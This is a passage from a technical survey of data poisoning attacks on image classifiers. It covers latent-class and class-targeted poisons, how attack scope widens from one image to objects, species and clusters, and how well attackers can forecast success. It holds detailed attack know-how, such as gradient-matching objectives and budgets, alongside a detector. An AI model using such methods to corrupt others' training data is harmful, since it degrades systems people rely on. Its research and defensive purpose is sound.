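An attacker can also make a classifier mislabel a whole class without a trigger if the class is missing from its official list of classes. In *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and Its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2026) add pictures of such a "latent" class to the training data under the label of a known class, so the network learns to treat the latent class as a variety of the known one. They suggest that an attacker could use this to defeat an access control system or make a classifier recognise a foe as a friend.

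They simulated the attack by treating one CIFAR-10 class as unknown and giving all its training images the label of one of the other nine. This produced 5,000 poisons alongside 45,000 clean images, far more poisons than most single-image attacks use. They trained 90 networks, one for each combination of unknown class and assigned label. On average, the networks gave the assigned label to 93.4% of new images from the unknown class. A clean network trained on the other nine classes would also have to give these images one of its nine labels, so its average rate across those labels would be one in nine, or about 11%. On ten classes from TinyImageNet, the attack succeeded 77.2% of the time.

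Accuracy on the known classes was 93.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.5% for clean networks, and 72.6% on TinyImageNet, compared with 74.0%. Per-class accuracy would not reveal the attack either, because the affected class does not appear in the test set. To measure the damage directly, a defender would need to know which extra class to test.

Yang and colleagues therefore propose a detector that needs only the trained network and 30 clean images from each known class. It searches for an artificial image z that the network labels with confidence, although its features do not resemble those of any known class:

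$$\min_z\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\big(0,\ \cos(\varphi(z),\mu_k)\big)+\lambda H(z).$$

The vector μ_k is the average of the features that matter most for recognising class k. The cosine measures how closely z's features point in the same direction as μ_k. H(z) is low when the network is confident about z's label, and λ sets the weight of H(z). The detector runs the search from 64 starting points and flags the network if it finds a confidently labelled image with a low enough similarity score. That image's label identifies the class that absorbed the latent class. On CIFAR-10, the images it found often had recognisable traits of the latent class, such as cross shapes for airplanes.

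The detector had an AUC of 0.89 on CIFAR-10 and 0.77 on TinyImageNet (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation). Two detectors built for backdoors scored between 0.36 and 0.60. Yang and colleagues had only ten clean networks per dataset for comparison, so the estimates of the detector's false alarm rate are rough. At an AUC of 0.77, the detector's scores for clean and poisoned networks also overlap considerably.

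### Other meanings of "class-targeted"

In Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, "class targeted" has a different meaning. The attacker wants to make an entire dataset useless for training, for example to stop others from using photographs copied from a social media site. A rule g pairs each class with a different one, and the attacker alters every training image so that an already trained network mistakes it for the paired class:

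$$\min_{\Delta}\ \sum_j \ell\big(F_{\theta^*}(x_j+\Delta_j),\,g(y_j)\big).$$

The parameters θ* of the trained network stay fixed, and each image keeps its original label y_j. Suppose g pairs dogs with cats. Every dog picture then contains faint features that a network associates with cats, but is still labeled "dog". A new network trained on these pictures learns to associate those features with dogs and later labels clean cats "dog". The same thing happens to every other class, which is why overall accuracy fell from 94.6% to 7.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 66.6% to 1.5% on ImageNet.

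"Class-targeted" here refers to the direction in which the attacker alters the training images. The intended scope is the whole test set. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) notes that attacks of this type usually require altering all the training data, and it lists this one under the name "Targeted Adversarial Poisoning". Another method in the same group uses "class-wise" changes. Several terms in this literature similarly describe something other than the images the attacker wants to affect:

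| Term | What it describes | Images the attacker wants mislabeled |
|---|---|---|
| "Class targeted" (Fowl and colleagues) | The class towards which the attacker alters each training image | All test images |
| "Single instance" (Zhao and Lao) | The number of poisons | Nearly all test images |
| "Sample-specific" (Wang and colleagues) | The trigger, which differs for each image | Any triggered image from the other classes |
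| "Error-specific" (Muñoz-González and colleagues) | The wrong label | Any set the attacker chooses |

The method of Fowl and colleagues can also be used for attacks that are class-targeted in the ordinary sense. In a face recognition test, where each person is a class, they altered only the photographs of the people they wanted to protect. Accuracy on those people was 8%, compared with 86% without poisoning.

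## Experiments that vary the scope of an attack

The single-image and class-wide attacks described so far differ in method, budget and training conditions, so comparing them doesn't isolate how much harder a broader target is to attack. A cleaner test keeps the method fixed and changes only the target images. Huang and colleagues ran such a test with MetaPoison. Other researchers have aimed one method at several photographs of the same car, at a species of bird, or at groups of images that a network represents similarly.

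### One method at four scopes

In MetaPoison, the attacker chooses poisons that lower the adversarial loss on a target after two simulated training steps. To widen the attack, Huang and colleagues replaced the loss on one image with the average loss over many. They tried four sets of targets: more than ten altered versions of one image, five different images, all birds, and all images of any class. For the two broadest attacks, they averaged the loss over random held-out images.

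The two narrower attacks had double-digit success rates, while the two broader ones raised the error rate by only a few percentage points. Huang and colleagues suggest that a loss covering many images places more constraints on the poisons. Small pixel changes that work for five images may not work for a thousand.

The gap is partly due to how success was measured, which was by the share of targets that received the adversarial label for the narrow attacks and by the rise in error rate for the broad ones. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images of birds, so a rise of three percentage points would mean about 30 more mislabeled birds, whereas complete success on five targets changes only five labels. The broad attacks changed a smaller share of their targets but probably more images in total.

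The attacks also differed in what the attacker knew. An attacker with five targets has all five images while designing the poisons. An attacker who targets every bird needs an effect that carries over to birds outside the sample, which may explain some of the lower success. Huang and colleagues did not separate the two causes or report how many other birds changed label when the attack aimed at one or five images.

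### Why similarity can matter more than number

Gradients make the idea of constraints more precise. A training step on a poison moves an image's prediction only to the extent that the two gradients overlap. Suppose that the attacker has m targets whose adversarial gradients are equally long, and that the average cosine between two of these gradients is r. If the poisons' gradient points exactly along the average of the m gradients, its average cosine with the individual targets' gradients is

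$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(m-1)\,r}{m}}.$$

For a single target this equals 1. The table gives values for larger sets.

| Similarity of the targets' gradients (r) | 5 targets | 10 targets | 1,000 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.23 |

When the targets are very similar, increasing their number from one to five reduces the overlap only a little, and increasing it from five to a thousand reduces it hardly any further. Five targets are enough to halve the overlap when they have little in common. As the number of targets m grows, the overlap approaches √r, where r is the similarity of the images.

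Real attackers never match the average perfectly, and gradients change during training. Still, the calculation predicts that an attack should lose little effectiveness when extended to near-copies of the target, and much more when extended to a varied class. Fort and colleagues found that gradients within a class stop pointing in similar directions once a network overfits, which would make whole classes harder to attack late in training.

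### Several photographs of one car

Aghakhani and colleagues extended Bullseye Polytope to several targets by placing the poisons around the average of the targets' features. They used photographs of cars on a turntable and kept the 14 cars that their clean networks recognised in more than 90% of views. For an attack with N known views, they took one photograph every 360/N degrees and tested the poisoned classifier on the remaining angles. The attacker used five poisons for every value of N.

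The gain on unseen views from using five known views of the car instead of one was over 16 points with fixed features and 12 points when the victim retrained every layer. This wider effect required more information about the car but no additional poisons.

Even attacks designed around one photograph were far from instance-targeted. When every layer was retrained, the network gave the adversarial label to 51% of the views the attacker had not used, compared with about a third when only the last layer was retrained. The number of layers retrained may not be the only reason for the difference, because the attack used with full retraining also matched features at several layers instead of one.

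In *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) used the same collection of cars but trained the victim from scratch. They began with the gradient-matching attack from *Witches' Brew* and one known view of a car. For each choice of known view, they counted how many images in each range of angles received the adversarial label. The attack worked well only on the range that contained the known view.

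This count comes close to mapping the attack's actual scope, because the angles order the neighbouring images by distance from the target. It suggests that the attack affected more than the one target photograph but far from all photographs of the car. Bullseye Polytope had a broader effect on the same kind of images, but the two experiments differed in training method, share of poison and pixel limit, so it isn't clear which of these explains the difference.

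### From one car to a species of bird

Chen and colleagues wanted poisons that would work on views the attacker had never seen. They gave the attacker ten of the roughly 100 photographs of each car and tested the poisons on the rest. The attacker altered 1% of CIFAR-10's training images, changing each pixel value by at most 16 on the 0–255 scale.

The original attack matches only the direction of two gradients: the poisons' average gradient g_p and the known targets' average adversarial gradient g_t. Chen and colleagues argue that its length matters too. Correctly labeled images usually have short gradients, so poisons that point the right way may still be too weak to overcome the clean images. One alternative is to minimise the Euclidean distance between g_p and g_t, which depends on both direction and length. The method they recommend multiplies the two measures:

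$$D(g_p,g_t)=\|g_p-g_t\|^2\,\big(1-\cos(g_p,g_t)\big).$$

The researchers repeated the comparison on bird species, using photographs from a separate collection. The attacker had 20 photographs of a species, and the researchers tested the poisoned classifier on other photographs of that species. The table shows the share of unseen photographs that received the adversarial label when the attacker's surrogate had the same architecture as the victim's network.

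| Victim's network | Cars: direction | Cars: distance | Cars: both | Birds: direction | Birds: distance | Birds: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | 30.4% | 75.4% | 76.5% | 14.5% | 48.5% | 50.7% |
| VGG11 | 75.2% | 77.3% | 84.4% | 47.5% | 58.3% | 61.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 82.4% | 87.3% | 90.1% | 59.9% | 65.9% | 71.2% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 67.0% | 68.1% | 81.9% | 37.5% | 64.2% | 65.3% |

The clean networks gave the adversarial label to at most 1.1% of car views, so the poison caused nearly all of the effect on cars. In every comparison, the attack succeeded less often on birds than on cars, by 4 to 30 points, even though the attacker had twice as many examples. Birds of one species vary more than views of one car, so this gap fits the prediction that an attack weakens as its targets become less alike. The poison budget also affected success more for birds than for cars.

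The car attacks gave the adversarial label to more than 80% of the unseen views of the target car without causing most other cars to be misclassified. On ResNet-18, overall accuracy was 92.2% without poison, 92.0% with direction, 91.9% with distance and 92.0% with both. The largest drop is about 20 correct answers in 10,000. Even if all 20 were cars, accuracy on CIFAR-10's 1,000 test cars would fall by only 2 points. These accuracy changes are net figures, however, and Chen and colleagues do not report how many images of similar cars changed label.

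### Why stronger poisons reach further

The one-step formula from the theory section explains why longer gradients widen the effect. Let g(x) be the gradient of the adversarial loss on an image x. If the attacker makes g_p longer without turning it, a training step lowers that loss further on every image for which the inner product of g(x) and g_p is positive. Chen and colleagues show that this includes any image that satisfies

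$$\|g(x)-g_t\|<c\,\|g_t\|,$$

where c is the cosine between g_p and g_t. Mislabeled targets have long gradients, so when c is close to 1 this region can be large.

Chen and colleagues count a large region as an advantage because it covers unseen photographs of the target object. The inequality applies equally to photographs of other objects, so an attacker with a single target who strengthened the poisons in this way would risk causing more of those to be misclassified, unless clean images kept the neighbours in their correct classes.

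### The best method for a group may not suit one image

Chen and colleagues also tested their methods on one known target, using the common benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues. In this test, the attacker designed the poisons on a ResNet-18 and could change each pixel value by at most 8, half the limit in the car and bird experiments on CIFAR-10.

| Method | ResNet-18 | MobileNet-V2 | VGG11 |
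|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| Distance | 19% | 7% | 30% |
| Both | 52% | 42% | 20% |

On ResNet-18, matching direction works better than matching distance, the reverse of the result for cars and birds. On VGG11, distance stays ahead. These results are only weak evidence that matching distance suits groups and matching direction suits single images, because the pixel limits differed and, in the single-target test, VGG11 was also a different design from the surrogate. In a further test on cars, with 100 ImageNet classes and a pixel limit of 8, direction beat distance even for unseen views, at 48.4% against 16.5%. Combining the two gave 56.2%.

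Retraining the surrogate had opposite effects in the two settings. Poisons can become outdated as they change the network they are meant to affect, so the attacker can pause, train the surrogate on the current poisons and then continue. More retraining raised success on cars and birds, but with one known target on ResNet-18, it lowered the combined method's success from 52% to 38%. Chen and colleagues give no explanation and say the result deserves further study.

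They also found that success on unseen images rose with the number of known photographs of the target but that, in the original direction-matching attack, it fell when the attacker added random crops and flips of those photographs. Chen and colleagues suggest that part of the poisons' effect is then wasted on changes that never occur when someone photographs the object again. They also photographed five household and office objects in two scenes to test the attack under varied lighting and background as well as viewpoint. With ten known photographs from each scene, the attack succeeded on 54.9% of the other photographs.

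### Groups that the network finds similar

In the car and bird experiments, the researchers chose the groups by what the images showed. Jagielski and colleagues also formed groups from a neural network's features. The attacker trains a network on an auxiliary dataset, takes each image's features from an inner layer, and clusters the images into 100 groups based on those features. To attack a group, the attacker adds images from it to the victim's training set under one wrong label, so the poisons are not clean-label.

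Jagielski and colleagues tested neural networks on two image datasets (CIFAR-10 and a set of faces), on film reviews, and on a table of US census data (Adult). On CIFAR-10, they grouped images by raw pixels and by each of four successive layers of a small network. When there were as many poisons as images in the group, the average rise in error over the five worst-hit of 100 groups was 18.7 points for groups based on pixels and 32.7 points for groups based on the last layer. An attack can apparently change the predictions for a whole group more easily when the group is compact in the layer where the network makes its decision. These averages cover only the worst-hit groups, so they don't represent a typical one.

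The groups were less useful when the attacker formed them with a different network from the victim's. In one test, the victim retrained every layer of a VGG-16. The five worst-hit groups lost 61.6 points when the attacker also used a VGG-16 to form the groups, but only about 16 points when the attacker used a ResNet-50. Two images can be neighbours for one network and not for another, which also makes it harder for an attacker to predict an attack's scope.

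Groups defined by human categories were also harder to attack than clusters the network had formed. Jagielski and colleagues compared the two kinds on the face dataset, with twice as many poisons as images in the group and a victim that retrained only the last layer. The five worst-hit groups defined by race and age lost 19.2 points on average, compared with 33.5 for the five worst-hit clusters.

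In the face experiments, attacks on clusters did more damage both inside and outside the targeted group when the victim trained all of a VGG-16 instead of only its last layer. With one poison per group image, the loss in the worst-hit groups rose from 13.2 to 38.5 points, and collateral damage rose from 0.3 to 2.9 points.

Even a small rate of collateral damage can affect many images. On CIFAR-10 with the fully retrained VGG-16, the worst-hit groups averaged about 181 of the attacker's 25,000 auxiliary images. The same share of the test set is about 72 images, and an error rise of 61.6 points would mislabel about 44 of them. Mean collateral damage was 1.3 points, or roughly 130 of the other 9,900 test images. Some of that may be ordinary variation between training runs, but if the poison caused most of it, the attack mislabeled more images outside the group than inside it.

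### A theory in which neighbours come free

Gupta and colleagues study an extreme case in which similar images always get the same prediction. They divide the data into subpopulations and use δ to measure how much a learning algorithm's predictions for one training image can differ from its predictions for the whole subpopulation. When δ is 0, the two cannot differ, so the algorithm must give each subpopulation its most common label to make the fewest training errors.

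An attacker who flips more than half the labels in such a subpopulation changes the prediction for every image in it, while flipping fewer than half has no effect. No attack in this model can affect one member alone, so the smallest possible scope is the subpopulation. The number of labels to flip grows with the subpopulation's size, and an attacker who targets a whole class has to flip more than half the labels in each of its subpopulations.

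Real networks only approximate this behaviour. Jagielski and colleagues, who proved a related result, report that no group they attacked fell to zero accuracy, even with two poisons per group image. Gupta and colleagues expect larger networks to come closer to the theoretical model because they can memorise small groups. In 1,626 label-flipping experiments on images and text, they found that networks with more parameters were more vulnerable to subpopulation attacks. If their explanation is right, larger networks should be easier to attack at the level of groups, but the theory gives no reason to expect that attackers could more easily spare a target's neighbours.

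### The resistance of clean data

In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) studied why some groups are much harder to attack than others. They used linear support vector machines, which separate two classes with a flat boundary, rather than neural networks. Their data were artificial two-dimensional points and the Adult census table, with no images. This setting is simple enough to show how the boundary moves.

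They measured a group's difficulty as the smallest number of poisons that made the classifier mislabel half of it, divided by the number of clean training examples. After leaving out groups that the clean classifier already mislabeled, they had 12,317 artificial groups and 2,736 census groups. In one artificial dataset whose classes were well separated, difficulty ranged from just over 5% to almost 36%. In a poorly separated one, the hardest group shown had a difficulty of 3.5%.

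Group size had no strong correlation with difficulty. Neither did the clean classifier's accuracy or loss on the group. The measure that did correlate strongly was

$$\min_{h:\ \text{error on group}\,\geq\,50\%} L(h;S_c)\;-\;L(h_c;S_c),$$

where L is the loss on the clean training set S_c, h_c is the clean classifier, and h is any of the candidate classifiers that mislabel at least half the group. The difference is small if some classifier can mislabel the group while still fitting the rest of the data well. It is large if every such classifier also makes many other mistakes. Rose and colleagues describe the clean data as resisting the attack in the second case.

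In one example, the narrower attack, which had fewer side effects, needed far fewer poisons. Their method starts with a target classifier that the attacker would like the victim to end up with, then adds poisons that push the victim towards it. For one group, they compared two such target classifiers. The attack needed 87 poisons when the target fitted the clean data well and 647 when it fitted them poorly. Both attacks mislabeled half the group, but in the second the attacker also used poisons on changes unrelated to the group.

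It is hard to turn the loss difference into a description that people could use to identify vulnerable groups. In the census data, two groups of women in clerical jobs differed only in their recorded relationship status. The groups were similar in size, and the classifier labeled both perfectly before poisoning, but the attack needed poison equal to 7% of the clean training set for one and 2% for the other. Rose and colleagues caution that stronger attacks might change the ranking and that their results may not carry over to more complex models. They suggest that the same relationships could hold in a network's feature space if it preserves the relevant distances, but they did not test this.

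### Settings that change the scope

The table lists the settings that these experiments varied. "More" means a larger share of the intended images unless the table mentions others. Most of the researchers wanted broader effects and measured success on their intended targets, so there is much less evidence about sparing unintended images.

| Setting and change | Effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
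| Layer: form groups at a deeper layer | More of the group mislabeled (Jagielski and colleagues) | Moderate for groups on one small network; no test of narrowing a single-image attack |
| Perturbation: allow larger pixel changes | More unseen cars and birds mislabeled (Chen and colleagues) | Moderate for the targets; no count of affected neighbours |
| Poison count: add more poisons | More unseen cars and especially birds mislabeled (Chen and colleagues) | Moderate for the targets; no count of affected neighbours |
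| Targets averaged over: add views of the same object | More unseen views mislabeled (Aghakhani and colleagues; Chen and colleagues) | Fairly strong, with two attacks and several training methods |
| Targets averaged over: extend to a class or all classes | Smaller share of targets mislabeled (Huang and colleagues) | Weak, because the measure of success also changed |
| Matching loss: match length as well as direction | More unseen cars and birds mislabeled (Chen and colleagues) | Moderate for the combined method; mixed for distance alone |
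| Surrogate: retrain it while designing poisons | More of a group mislabeled, but lower success on one known target (Chen and colleagues) | Weak, because pixel limits and test conditions also differed |
| Victim's training: train all layers instead of the last | More errors inside and outside the group (Jagielski and colleagues) | Moderate, from one network design on faces |
| Victim's network: use more parameters | More of a group mislabeled (Gupta and colleagues) | Fairly strong for label flipping on images and text |

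Aghakhani and colleagues found that, with five poisons and a fixed feature extractor, raising the perturbation limit beyond a moderate level hardly affected the attack's success, because larger pixel changes did not overcome the influence of clean images close to the target. Adding more poisons helped because they could outnumber those clean neighbours.

### Does breadth or narrowness cost more?

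The results of the 2018 StingRay experiment and MetaPoison seem to conflict on whether narrowing an attack makes it harder or easier. In the StingRay experiment, Suciu and colleagues found that poison aimed at one image also affected its neighbours, and they thought that sparing the neighbours would take more poison. With MetaPoison, Huang and colleagues found that their attack became less successful as they added targets.

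The two results are compatible if the amount of poison needed does not rise steadily with the scope of the attack. StingRay's bystanders were similar to the target, whereas Huang and colleagues' broad attacks had to move a whole class or the whole test set. The attack that needs the least poison might then be one that moves the target together with its closest neighbours. An attacker would need more poison to exclude those neighbours or to reach less similar members of the class.

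The results for the turntable cars support part of this account. Five poisons caused the classifier to mislabel about half of a car's unseen views, and Chen and colleagues reached 90% with the 1% budget that other researchers have used for single images. But the strongest version, that an attack can target a few similar images with no more poisons than it needs for one, does not hold in general. Jagielski and colleagues tested it by giving the *Witches' Brew* attack 30 CIFAR-10 targets at once. In 24 attacks the targets came from one cluster, and in another 24 they were random images from one class. Each attack had 500 poisons.

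The attack caused the classifier to mislabel 13.4% of the similar targets and 7.2% of the random ones, or about four images out of 30 compared with two. Both rates are far below the 90% success that Geiping and colleagues reported for the same kind of attack on one target. Results also varied widely between attacks. The best attack on a group of similar images succeeded on 95% of its targets, while the best on a random group succeeded on 30%. A group of similar images is therefore easier to attack than a random group of the same size, but only occasionally as easy as a single image.

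The cars may have been so much easier to attack than the clusters because fewer clean training images counteract the poison. CIFAR-10 contains no other photographs of the particular car on the turntable, whereas a cluster of CIFAR-10 test images usually has many correctly labeled counterparts in the training set. The views of a car are probably also more alike than 30 images from one cluster, which could explain the difference too. None of the experiments separates these two explanations.

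The same resistance could determine whether a narrow attack is harder than a broad one. StingRay's poisons arrived in a few concentrated batches after ordinary training, when clean images had little chance to restore the neighbours' labels, so sparing the neighbours would require more selective poisons. In the support vector machines of Rose and colleagues, every clean example took part in the full training, and unnecessary damage made the attack harder. When a network is trained from scratch, clean images may therefore keep an attack somewhat narrow without extra effort from the attacker, which would fit the small losses of overall accuracy in *Witches' Brew*. None of these experiments measured how many poisons it takes to change a target's label while keeping its nearest neighbours' labels fixed, so the suggestion by Suciu and colleagues remains untested.

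The evidence that mislabeling every member of a group takes a lot of poison is firmer, though it comes from different kinds of model. Rose and colleagues first required their attacks to mislabel the whole group, but a few outliers often determined how much poison was needed, so they lowered the goal to half. Image classes also have many unusual members, so an attacker who can mislabel typical dogs with little poison may need far more for the rest.

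## Repeated-training studies: what full knowledge lets an attacker predict

An attacker with full knowledge can test an attack in advance by training copies of the victim's classifier on the poisoned data. How well these tests predict the outcome depends on how much results vary between targets and between training runs. Researchers have measured both kinds of variation, sometimes with thousands of networks, but have recorded much less about images that resemble the targets.

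### Some targets are much easier than others

Huang and colleagues tested MetaPoison on every pairing of a target class with a poison class in CIFAR-10. To reduce computation, they used a tenth of the training set and poisoned 10% of that subset. For each pairing, they attacked five targets and trained two victim networks per target. The attack could succeed with every pairing, though trucks were the hardest targets and frogs the easiest.

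They also used poisoned frog images to attack 20 airplane images, and success varied widely among them. They concluded that success depends more on the target image than on the pair of classes. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the figure for each pair is an average over five targets, which hides much of the variation between images.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* They used gradient matching, the method from *Witches' Brew*, to attack the first 100 airplanes in CIFAR-10's test set. They tried all nine wrong labels for each airplane, which made 900 attacks, and trained eight networks from different random starts for each attack. The success rate averaged 79% but varied widely between attacks. About 59% worked in all eight networks, while 17% worked in three or fewer.

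Luck in training cannot explain this split. If every attack had the same 79% chance of working in any network, only about 15% would work in all eight and about 1% in three or fewer. But eight networks are a small sample. An attack that succeeds in 92% of networks has roughly an even chance of working in all eight, so some of the attacks that always worked would probably fail occasionally if more networks were trained.

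The choice of wrong label also affects success, but less than the choice of image does. In a larger test by Xu and colleagues, success on airplanes ranged from 57% with the hardest label to 74% with the easiest, a gap of 17 points. Among attacks using the hardest label, the standard deviation between images was 42 points. The test exaggerates the differences between images, because half were expected to be very easy and half very hard. Its results still support the conclusion of Huang and colleagues, and resemble the large differences in difficulty that Rose and colleagues found between subpopulations.

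### Forecasting success from clean networks

Xu and colleagues looked for ways to predict these differences without running an attack. Their simplest measure, ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA), is based on how consistently clean networks label an image correctly during training:

$$\text{EPA}(x_t)=\frac{\#\{(r,e):\ F_{r,e}(x_t)=y_t\}}{R\,N}.$$

Here F_{r,e} is the r-th of R networks after e of its N training epochs, y_t is the correct label of the target x_t, and # is the number of pairs (r, e) for which the network labels x_t correctly. For CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues trained 100 networks for 40 epochs each, so an image's EPA is the share of its 4,000 predictions that were correct. Images that networks learn early and rarely get wrong afterwards have an EPA close to 1.

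In each class, they attacked the 50 images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest. For airplanes, the attack succeeded 47% of the time in the high group and 94% in the low group. Clean networks already mislabel some images in the low group, and an attack succeeds trivially if it aims for the label the network would give anyway. But a network gives each image only one label, so at most one attempt in nine can be trivial. Leaving those out would lower the 94% to no less than 93%.

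EPA predicted the attack's success much better than the finished network's confidence did. Xu and colleagues compared two groups of airplanes that they wanted classified as birds. The finished networks gave the correct label nearly the same average probability in both groups, 99.85% in the first and 99.99% in the second. The attack succeeded on 47% of the first group, whose average EPA was 0.996, and on 91% of the second, whose average EPA was 0.925.

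A larger poison budget did not remove the difference between easy and hard targets. For ten hard targets (images with high EPA), the attack's success rate was 64% with a 1% budget, 70% with 1.5%, 78% with 2% and 73% with 5%. For ten easy targets (images with low EPA), a 0.1% budget was enough to reach 70%, so the hard targets needed about 15 times as much poison for the same success rate.

The measure is much less useful for ordinary images. In a random sample of 200 airplanes, the correlation between EPA and the success of gradient matching was −0.14, so EPA accounted for about 2% of the variation. For Bullseye Polytope it was −0.51, or about 26%. On TinyImageNet, the relationship sometimes reversed. With one of the two adversarial labels tested, gradient matching succeeded 66% of the time on images with the highest EPA and 25% on those with the lowest. Xu and colleagues think the networks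 had not learned the 200 classes well enough for their predictions during training to be informative.

EPA also gives the same forecast for every wrong label. To distinguish between labels, Xu and colleagues introduced the poisoning distance:

$$\delta=\min\{\eta>0:\ F_{\theta_c-\eta g}(x_t)=y^{adv}\},\qquad g=\nabla_\theta\,\ell\big(F_{\theta_c}(x_t),y^{adv}\big).$$

The calculation starts with a clean network's parameters θ_c and takes a single training step on the target under its adversarial label. δ is the smallest step size that makes the network assign the target that label, and an attacker can find it by repeatedly narrowing the range of possible sizes. The calculation requires no training data and takes 1.3 seconds for all nine wrong labels.

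Their last measure, τ, estimates how much poison an attacker would need to bring the victim's network to the parameters θ_p = θ_c − δg. It uses a theorem that Lu, Kamath and Yu developed for attacks on overall accuracy. Training can settle at θ_p only if the gradients of the clean images and the poisons cancel out there, and each poison can contribute only so much. The poison budget ε must therefore satisfy

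$$\varepsilon\ \ge\ \tau=\max\left\{\frac{\langle\theta_p,\ \bar g(\theta_p)\rangle}{C_K},\ 0\right\},$$

where ḡ(θ_p) is the average gradient of the loss on the clean training images and C_K is a constant that depends only on the number of classes. The averages that Xu and colleagues report for τ range from 0.04% to 0.34% of the training set, or roughly 20 to 170 images. These figures are not minimum budgets for changing the target's label, because the attacker may be able to reach a different network that also mislabels the target and requires less poison.

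Xu and colleagues tested both measures by comparing the hardest and easiest wrong labels in each class. Average δ was larger for the hardest label in eight of the ten classes, and so was average τ. Both measures failed on horses, and each failed on a different second class. Values for individual images overlapped heavily. For airplanes, δ averaged 0.119 (standard deviation 0.042) with the hardest label and 0.105 (standard deviation 0.030) with the easiest. The measures were more useful among images with similar EPA, where they separated easy attacks from hard ones better than EPA did.

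This is the best evidence that an attacker can characterise part of the problem without running an attack. The forecasts concern only the target's label, but the poisoning distance could also be used to test, with little computation, whether other images are affected. Calculating it produces an altered network, θ_p, so an attacker could run the whole test set through θ_p and list the other images whose labels have changed. Xu and colleagues do not report such a list. The test would also need checking against real attacks, in which the poison acts over many small training steps while clean images counteract its effect.

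### The same poison can succeed in one run and fail in the next

Huang and colleagues measured how much the outcome for a single target varies between training runs. They trained 72 networks at each poison budget and tracked the adversarial loss on one bird image, using a version of the loss that is negative when the network labels the bird "dog" and positive otherwise. Without poison, the loss ended at about 12 and was always positive. With a 5% budget, it was about −6 and almost always negative. With a 0.5% budget, it was near zero, so some networks mislabeled the bird and others did not.

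The 72 networks at each budget differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the starting parameters and the order of the training images. An attacker who knew everything except the seed could predict the result with a 5% budget but not with 0.5%. The loss also fluctuated from step to step, so in a borderline case the label the network gives the bird may depend on when the developer stops training.

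Huang and colleagues also separated variation in the victim's training from variation in the poisons. They designed six sets of 500 poisoned dog images for the same bird, using a different random seed each time, and trained 300 networks on each set. About half the networks trained on each set mislabeled the bird. The six distributions of the adversarial loss were almost identical and centred near zero, so nearly all the uncertainty came from the victim's training.

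Ilyas and Engstrom express the limit this places on any forecast as

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f-f)^2\big]=\big(\hat f-\mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}(f).$$

Here f is the outcome of a run, such as the target's margin, and f̂ is the forecast. The first term measures how far the forecast is from the average outcome, and a better forecasting method can reduce it. The second term is the variation between runs, which no method can reduce without knowing the seed. If poison changes a bird's label in half of all runs, even a perfect forecaster can only guess the outcome of the next run. Fixing every random choice removes the second term, although in the StingRay experiment the software added randomness that the attacker did not control.

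The loss that the attacker minimises when designing poisons can also be a poor predictor of success. In another MetaPoison test, the attacker used poisoned frog images to target an airplane image with a 10% budget. The average adversarial loss on the surrogates, two training steps ahead, fell from about 9 to about 4 in the first 25 rounds of design and then stopped improving. It never became negative, so an attacker watching only this loss would have expected failure. Huang and colleagues also saved the poisons at various stages and fully trained 20 networks on each version. The success rate in those networks kept rising for up to 200 rounds, because small effects accumulated over many training steps.

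They also found that 500 poisons drawn at random from a set of 5,000 worked better than 500 designed together, so the ordinary design procedure had evidently not found the best set of 500. The budget at which an attack begins to succeed therefore depends on the attack method as well as the classifier, and a better method could succeed with less poison. The boundary between narrow and broad effects also depends on the method, so if one method cannot spare the target's neighbours, another might.

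### Finding the training images that a prediction depends on

A different approach is to ask which existing training images keep a test image's label in place. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, trained 300,000 small networks, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. For each test image x, they then fitted a formula that predicts its margin from the set S of training images used:

$$\hat m_x(S)=a_x+\sum_{j\in S} b_{x,j}.$$

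With several classes, the margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The weight b_{x,j} estimates how much training image j adds to the margin. A penalty on large weights tends to make the formula depend on relatively few training images. For new random halves of the training set, the predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the actual margins, which were averaged over 100 networks per half.

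Ilyas and colleagues used these weights to measure how fragile predictions are. For each of 300 test images, they removed the training images with the largest weights, retrained several networks and checked whether the average margin had become negative. Removing 250 or fewer training images was enough for about half the test images, and removing fewer than 40 was enough for a fifth. The best competing method needed more than 600 removals to reach a fifth.

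Mislabeling training images was even more effective than removing them. For half the test images, 35 wrong labels (0.07% of the training set) were enough. This attack changes no pixels, though it is not clean-label. Because the test uses an average margin, some individual networks could still label the image correctly.

*How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (2023) describes another method for finding such sets. Removing only tens of training examples changed many predictions, and retraining almost always confirmed the change. The model had been confident in some of these predictions, which fits Xu and colleagues' finding that a finished network's confidence is a poor predictor of how easy an image is to attack.

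Datamodels could also help an attacker predict an attack's scope. The same 300,000 networks provide a formula for each of the 10,000 test images. For any set of training images to remove, the attacker could add up their weights in each formula to predict the change for every bystander. Ilyas and colleagues tested such predictions for sets of 10 to 1,280 removed images and found a correlation of 0.96 between the predicted and actual changes. But they measured each change on the test image for which they had chosen the set, not on its neighbours.

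Repeated-training studies found that removing certain training images changed accuracy on whole subpopulations of test images that shared a visual feature, such as similar poses and colours. The formulas are less useful for predicting the effects of clean-label poisons, because they have no weights for altered images that were never in the training set.

### Differentiating through a whole training run

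Huang and colleagues looked only two training steps ahead because they considered the full two-level problem intractable. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) showed that one part of the problem is now manageable. They computed the exact gradient of a trained network's performance with respect to the pixels of its training images, rather than the images' weights as in *MAGIC*.

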